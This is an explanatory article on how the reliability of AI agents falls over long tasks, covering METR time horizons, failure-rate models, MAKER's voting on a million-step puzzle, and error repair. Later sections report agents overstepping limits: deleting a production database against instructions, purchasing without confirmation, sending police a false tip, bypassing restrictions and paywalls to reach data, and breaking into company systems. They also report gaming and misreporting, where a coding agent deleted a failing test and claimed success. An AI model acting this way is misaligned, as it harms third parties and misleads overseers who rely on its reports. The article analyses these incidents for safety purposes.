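These results came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It estimates the length of tasks that lack reliable timings. It then runs the agent six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses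 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. 1,000 one-hour math problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual threshold of 50% success. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

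The most recent figures for both thresholds come from a May 2026 METR report. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the report put the best public models' 50% horizon at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours.

All these figures have wide margins of error. In May, METR put the 50% horizon at anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. Its test then had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks. The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.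 The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If setup mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

The May figures don't fit a constant failure rate well. The 80% horizon was one-eighth of the 50% horizon, but Ord's model predicts about a third. The AI models therefore failed at short tasks more often than their half-lives would suggest.

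Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use to model how long parts last:

**success = e^(−(t / λ)^k)**

The scale λ sets how long the tasks can be, and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is less than 1, as it does for products whose defects mostly show up early. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. People had an even lower k, about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks.

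Ord therefore gave up the constant rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts k at about 0.6 for most agents, with little change as models have improved. The table shows the effect for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant rate (k = 1) | Longest task, falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min |
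| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 seconds |

On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the agent with the falling failure rate succeeds more often than the one with the constant rate, completing 35% of 24-hour tasks compared with 25%.

METR's curve, a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, fits the data about as well as the Weibull. But the two curves give very different estimates at high success rates. Ord notes that the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is only a twentieth as long on the Weibull as on the logistic curve. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. For now, a company that needs 99% success can't work out from METR's data how long a task it can safely give an agent, so it has to test the agent on its own short tasks.

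The choice of curve may have exaggerated the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR (2026) found that failures on very easy tasks flatten its logistic curve too much. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to the May figures, the horizons would be 7.8 and 3 hours, a ratio of 2.6. That is slightly below the 3.1 that a constant failure rate would give.

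A constant failure rate per human minute also can't explain why tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this plateau in METR's data after dropping the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Outside that range, difficulty did rise steadily. At a constant rate, an agent with a one-hour half-life should complete 98% of two-minute tasks and only 71% of 30-minute ones.

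### Easy and hard work in one average

Even if k is about 0.6, that doesn't necessarily mean agents become more reliable as they work. METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks, and doesn't follow one task from beginning to end. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average success rate will fall more slowly than a single constant failure rate predicts, even if each task's own failure rate is constant.

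OpenAI's data on its own research show how large such differences can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

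If checking training runs and inference code tasks each take a person three hours, the agents' half-life under Ord's model is nearly nine hours for the first and an hour and a half for the second. The table extends both to longer tasks and averages them with equal weight.

| Task length | Training-run checks | Inference code | Average | Constant rate fitted to the three-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
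| 3 hours | 79% | 25% | 52% | 52% |
| 6 hours | 62% | 6% | 34% | 27% |
| 12 hours | 39% | 0.4% | 20% | 7% |

The average falls slowly because almost all the successes at 12 hours are training-run checks. A Weibull curve through the averages at 3 and 12 hours has a k of about 0.66, close to the value for real agents, even though the failure rate doesn't fall over time in either kind of work. Differences between tasks could therefore explain much of what Hamilton found. METR's human results may have a similar explanation, since they combine workers of different ability.

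The 46% also implies a much shorter horizon than METR's tests do. If the typical task took three hours, the half-life was about 2.7 hours, compared with a working week for GPT-6 Astra. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models. He derived those estimates from the models' scores on another index, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but a large gap is plausible. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, whereas real research depends on things only colleagues know, and it's often unclear when a job is finished. Researchers may also give agents mostly jobs they expect the agents to manage, in which case the success rate on all research tasks would be lower than 46%.

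### Ten open models on 396 tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) directly tested how success falls as tasks get longer and concluded that it falls faster than the simple model predicts. They gave ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. Each model tried each task three times in each of two setups, a total of 23,392 runs. In the basic setup, success rates averaged 76.3% on tasks that take people up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of up to half an hour, 50.5% on tasks of up to two hours, and 52.1% on anything longer.

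The test for faster decline assumes that the number of steps doubles from each group to the next. A model that completes a share p of the short tasks should then complete p² of the medium ones and p⁴ of the long ones. The table applies this to all ten models, extends it to p⁸ for the longest tasks, and averages the results.

| Human time | Average success | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | |
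| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 45.6% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 29.0% |

Success falls slightly faster than predicted at first, and then much more slowly. Khanal and colleagues base their conclusion partly on two models. Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of the long tasks, where the formula predicts 33.0%, and Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of the medium tasks, where it predicts 28.6%. But Qwen3 30B is the only one of the ten models clearly below the prediction on long tasks. Mistral Nemo also completed 12.1% of those, above the predicted 8.2%. Six of the ten models did better on the longest tasks than on the long ones. This can't happen if longer tasks only add more chances to fail, so some of the longest tasks must be easier for an agent.

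Document processing probably explains part of this. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a coding task of the same length needs 15 to 25. They also scored how much of each task the agents finished. This score fell from 0.90 on the shortest coding tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

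The decline is even slower when task length is measured in human minutes. If a typical short task takes a person three minutes and a typical long one takes an hour, a constant failure rate per minute would reduce DeepSeek V3's success rate from 92.9% to 23%. The model completed 84.8% of the long tasks. Across such varied work, the failure rate isn't constant per step or per minute, so a buyer can't use an agent's success rate on short coding tasks to predict its success rate on long document tasks.

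Khanal and colleagues also point to runs that ended before the agent finished the first part of the task. For the model GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The researchers take this as evidence that early mistakes lead to later ones. It seems to be better evidence that the longest tasks start with harder work, because an agent that fails at the first part has had little time to build on its own mistakes.

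### When one mistake leads to another

If the first mistake always ruins a task, later mistakes don't affect the success rate. Self-reinforcing errors steepen the decline in success when a mistake doesn't ruin the task immediately but makes later failures more likely. For example, an agent may write down the wrong file name, which does no harm until it needs the file.

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.5% chance of ruining the task and a 1% chance of making a smaller mistake. After a smaller mistake, its chance of ruining the task rises to 5% per step.

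| Steps | Success | Constant rate fitted to the ten-step result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 93% |
| 20 | 85% | 87% |
| 40 | 67% | 76% |
| 80 | 38% | 58% |

Short tests hardly reveal the problem, because few runs last long enough for a small mistake to matter. At 80 steps, the agent fails 62% of the time instead of the predicted 42%.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether accuracy falls within individual runs. It covered 10,664 runs by nine older models on artificial tasks, such as keeping track of several account balances, in which a program could check every step. In long runs, accuracy per step averaged 0.58 in the first third and 0.44 in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered from it.

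Mittal concludes that the failure rate rises during a run. But accuracy per step would fall even if agents made new mistakes at a constant rate, as long as they didn't recover. If an agent has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step and gets every step wrong from then on, its average accuracy in a 30-step run falls from 90% in the first ten steps to 60% in the last ten. To find out whether the failure rate itself rises, an analyst would have to measure how often each step goes wrong in runs with no earlier errors.

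In Mittal's study, a constant failure rate best described overall success in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. The drop was clearest in a test where the agent had to follow a chain of links, looking up each one to discover the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, and succeeded 87% of the time with eight. At a constant failure rate, it would then have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. These percentages could come from as few as 15 trials at each length, but even then chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

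The number of steps that depend on each other seems to matter more than the amount of text in the prompt. When Mittal gave the models a shortened history, success fell faster as tasks got longer than it did with the full history. Success fell at about the same rate whether the models received all the instructions in a single prompt or one at a time. Khanal and colleagues found that a notepad for saving observations didn't improve scores on long tasks for any of their ten models.

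Averages can hide a steep decline here too. Mittal reports a mean accuracy of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, although 0.61⁸ is only 2%. The 42% is probably an average over all the models and tasks, in which case a few nearly perfect model-task combinations would keep it high while many others are close to zero.

### Succeeding every time

An agent's average success rate also doesn't show whether it will do the same job correctly every time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. If every task had the same success probability p, and the attempts were independent, pass^k would equal p^k. An agent with a 50% success rate would then succeed eight times in a row on 0.4% of tasks.

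Real agents usually do better than that, because some tasks are easy for them and others impossible. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50%, but its pass^8 would be about 33%, almost entirely from the tasks it always completes. In general, pass^k is the average of p^k across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. This is always at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k.

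Khanal and colleagues cite a similar result from τ-bench, a test that includes customer service tasks for a shop. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was 25%. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, its pass^8 would have been 2%.

Whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated affects who bears the harm. Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent to run their payroll every week, and it succeeds 95% of the time. If every company has the same 5% chance of a failure each week, only about 69 will get through a year without one. If the agent instead always works for 950 companies and always fails for the other 50, the expected total is the same, 2,600 failures a year. But the 50 companies will probably notice in the first week and stop using it, so most of those failures will never happen. When failures are spread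 evenly, a company may see months of correct payrolls and stop checking them before the first failure.

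## The per-step reliability a million-step task requires

Solving the simplest model of a long task, success = (1 − ε)^n, for ε gives the highest error rate per step that still allows a chosen probability of success, S, over n steps:

**ε = 1 − S^(1/n)**

For small error rates this is almost exactly −ln(S)/n, so a task with ten times as many steps allows a tenth of the error rate per step. The table shows how often a step may fail.

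| Steps in the task | For a 50% chance of success | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 100 million |

A 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps requires a per-step error rate of at most about 10⁻⁵, and a 50% chance of completing a million steps requires at most 7 × 10⁻⁷. By the rule of three, confirming the lower rate would take 4.3 million steps without an error.

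### A million moves without a mistake

Researchers at the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT company, and the University of Texas at Austin completed a task of this length with a language model that made about one error per 1,000 steps (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The task was the puzzle Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. At one error per 1,000 moves, the chance of getting them all right would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

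The system, MAKER, splits the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the model makes a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current arrangement of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns a move and the resulting arrangement, and both go into the next prompt. The model never receives the reasoning behind earlier moves, so that reasoning can't mislead it.

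MAKER also discards, rather than tries to fix, answers that are longer than 750 tokens (fragments of words) or in the wrong format, such as an arrangement that doesn't list every disk exactly once. Long answers often mean that the model is repeating the same reasoning. Above about 700 tokens, roughly 10% of answers were wrong, a hundred times the usual rate.

Finally, MAKER collects answers for each move until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k set to 3, the first three answers settle a move if they all match. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

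### How voting reduces errors

Suppose that an answer is right with probability p, and that all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for a vote. In any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, it gets k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence that the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, however long it is. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, and the probability of choosing the wrong answer is:

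**1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)**

If p is 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong choice 99 times rarer.

| Required lead, k | Wrong choices | Chance of a million correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

With k at 3, the system averages about one wrong choice per million moves, so it has roughly a one-in-three chance of making none. A k of 3 was enough for MAKER because its model was right about 99.9% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing.

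One perfect run is weak evidence for that 99.9%, since it can't rule out a true success rate as low as 5%. The voting record is better evidence, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of votes, as the theory predicts.

### What voting costs

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step needs about k/(2p − 1) votes. The table shows what a 95% chance of completing a million steps would require.

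| Error rate of a single answer | Required lead, k | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

Longer tasks add little to the cost per step because the required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a 1% error rate, raising k from 4 to 5 is enough for a task about 100 times as long.

MAKER needed at least 3.1 million answers. Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves and combined it with the model's price to predict the total cost. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest predicted cost, by thousands of dollars. An expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it had made no errors and needed only one answer per move.

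Dividing the task into small steps matters as much as the voting. If each call made 100 moves, two answers would match only if all 100 moves did. At a 1% error rate per move, the paper's cost formula implies that calls of 100 moves would double the cost of the task, and calls of 1,000 moves would multiply it by about 17,000.

### When the votes are wrong together

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate and that the answers to a step are independent. Voting helps on a step only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose the model gets 999,999 steps right almost every time but gives the same wrong answer to the remaining step 60% of the time. Its average error rate is tiny, but the vote goes wrong on that step 77% of the time with k at 3, and requiring more votes by raising k to 4 increases that to 84%.

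MAKER came closest to this problem on move 10,241, which took 18 votes when most moves took three. In two wrong answers from the published samples, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one, and so moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. One answer listed disk 13 at the bottom of the new stack and the other listed it at the top, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the vote for the wrong move. A few lines of code that checked the rules would have rejected both.

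Before the full run, the researchers tested for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves. It got no move wrong both times. But at an error rate of one in 1,000, a test of this size would be expected to find only 0.01 such moves if errors were independent, and only about one if shared errors were 100 times as common as that.

In the full run, when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than the one or two times expected if errors were independent. Discarding long or badly formatted answers instead removed some of these shared errors. The paper suggests rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, though errors with a common cause would remain.

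### Less regular tasks

Meyerson and colleagues answer two objections to their choice of puzzle. The first is that a short program could solve it. They reply that they wanted to test whether an unreliable component can carry out a very long task, and the puzzle makes that easy to check. The second is that real projects can survive a few mistakes. They reply that allowing no mistakes exposes rare errors that researchers would otherwise overlook, and that some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any.

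These replies are fair, but the puzzle is also unusually convenient in other ways. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps, so the experiment tested whether the model can follow a plan, not make one, as they acknowledge. They could also measure p in advance because they knew the correct answer to every move, which a company that uses agents to prepare lawsuits does not.

The paper includes a smaller experiment on multiplication, in which the model also had to plan. Some agents split a problem into two simpler ones, others solved the parts or combined the results, and voting decided the result of each stage. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication has one exact answer, whereas two good legal arguments will rarely match word for word. Another model would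 have to judge whether the arguments are equivalent, and that model could also be wrong.

Letting agents discuss their answers isn't a simple extension of voting either, because an agent that reads a mistaken argument before it votes no longer provides an independent vote. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) proposes a mathematical theory of how agents can check each other, and finds that MAKER's structure broadly fits it. But the theory doesn't cover open debate, because agents in a debate can make confident, persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

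### Catching and repairing errors

An agent can also act first, check the result, and undo any mistake. If it catches and repairs a share c of its errors, its chance of completing the task becomes:

**success = (1 − ε(1 − c))^n**

The table applies this to a task of 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate.

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
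| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Catching 99% of errors has the same effect as making the agent 100 times as reliable, and is often much easier. For example, a programmer can run a test suite after every change. Most of the benefit comes from catching the last few errors, because an agent that repairs half its mistakes still almost never finishes.

Confirming a high c also takes many errors. By the rule of three, a check must catch 299 errors in a row to show that it catches at least 99% of them, which takes about 30,000 steps at this error rate. Those errors have to resemble the ones the agent will make at work. A check that catches every crash but no wrong totals will have a very different c in accounting than in programming.

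An agent may be poor at checking its own work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. A failed test or an error message provides that information, as long as the agent doesn't change the test.

Coding agents sometimes report success when they have failed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to convert a set of software tests, deleted one it couldn't get to work, and reported the conversion as complete. Zhang, who works at the AI research lab Transluce, used a language model to look for such behavior in real coding sessions. Agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. The two groups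 may have used different agents for different work, so neither rate can be applied to another company. At 1.8%, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would get 180 misleading reports a day, and anyone who estimated c from agents' reports would set it too high.

### Errors that can't be undone

The repair formula gives the chance of finishing a task, but an agent can finish and still do harm along the way. In the 1,000-step example, the agent makes ten errors on average, whether or not it later repairs them. Suppose 2% of its errors are irreversible, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. About 18% of runs will then include at least one irreversible error. Raising c from 99% to 99.9% improves the completion rate from 90% to 99% but leaves the 18% unchanged, because the check happens after the action.

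Voting can still prevent such errors if it comes before the action. Once a message is sent, a record deleted or a glass dropped, voting can only identify the mistake. MAKER's agents only proposed moves, and no move was carried out until the vote was over. An email agent could similarly draft a message five times and send it only if the drafts agree on the recipient.

Some of these errors have already happened. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Whether an error can be reversed often depends on precautions that have nothing to do with the model, such as keeping a recent backup of the database.

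### Claude's actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported several actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model came across a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up tip. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms in general.

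The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, too late for any internal check to prevent harm. The safeguard that worked was the police system, which had marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. They fall into four categories, which also include running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Persistence also makes an agent good at recovering from errors. An agent that tries another route after a web page fails to load will finish more tasks. But if it does the same when a page requires a fee, it may take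 data without paying, as Claude Mythos 5 did with a state agency's database, and a success rate would count that as a recovery too.

The report can't be used to calculate how often this happens. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. If such actions occurred in one run in a million, a company with ten million runs a day would still have ten a day.

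Anthropic has published counts for an earlier, more serious group of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the first count, from July, of six runs. Anthropic found a seventh in August and then searched much more widely.

| Runs or transcripts counted | Number | Break-ins | Rate |
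|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests in the first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The rates differ by a factor of about 2,900, although they describe nearly the same events. The lowest is low mostly because it includes transcripts in which a break-in was hardly possible. Four of the seven runs attacked the same target in the same exercise, so the seven are closer to four independent events.

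The rate was far higher when Anthropic simulated the situation that led to the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. This suggests the incidents were rare mainly because the situation was rare. A customer who often gives agents impossible tasks and an open internet connection could see many more incidents, even with the same model.

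Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also built a tool that, in testing, blocked every case from the October report. That is a sensible first test, but if there were 20 cases, for example, the tool could still miss up to 14% of similar ones. Blocking an action in advance is still the right approach for errors that can't be undone, because it reduces h and a later repair can't.

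### Robots with many physical steps

MAKER's kind of voting can help a robot choose a plan, but it can't correct a grasp the robot has already made. Voting on grasps beforehand is also hard, because two good grasps may differ by a millimeter and so never match exactly. If the camera has misjudged where a glass is, every proposed grasp will be wrong in the same way. Most of a robot's reliability over long tasks therefore has to come from noticing failures and recovering from them.

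Amazon's 2025 stowing trial shows how much recovery can help. The robot failed in 14.1% of its 100,000 attempts, but in 66% of those failures it kept hold of the item and could try again. Suppose it must put 20 items on shelves without a defect, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt.

| What the robot can recover from | Chance of completing 20 items |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
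| Failures in which it keeps the item | 33% |
| Those failures and drops | 78% |
| Everything except damage | 94% |

The repair formula would give 37% in the second row, because it ignores the chance that a retry also fails. This omission hardly matters at a 1% error rate, but it does at 14%. The real figure is probably lower still, since an item that didn't fit the first time may not fit the second time either.

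Teaching the robot to pick up what it drops would more than double the completion rate. No recovery skill would help with the last 6%, because the robot can't repair a crushed box. By contrast, Humanoid's ring-moving robot recovered from every missed grasp, apparently because a missed ring stays in the bin.

The order of the steps matters too. A robot that clears a table can check that a tray is level before it lifts the glasses, while a mistake is still easy to correct. It can also leave the wine glasses until last, so that it doesn't reach over them for everything else. Both precautions reduce the share of errors that break something, even though they don't make the robot's grasps more accurate.

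Few household jobs take a million steps, but the hypothetical household robot makes a million manipulations in five and a half years. Some of them can fail, as long as none causes an injury. At its rate of one injury per million manipulations, the robot has a 37% chance of getting through those years without hurting anyone. Raising that chance to 99% would require an injury rate of one per 100 million manipulations.
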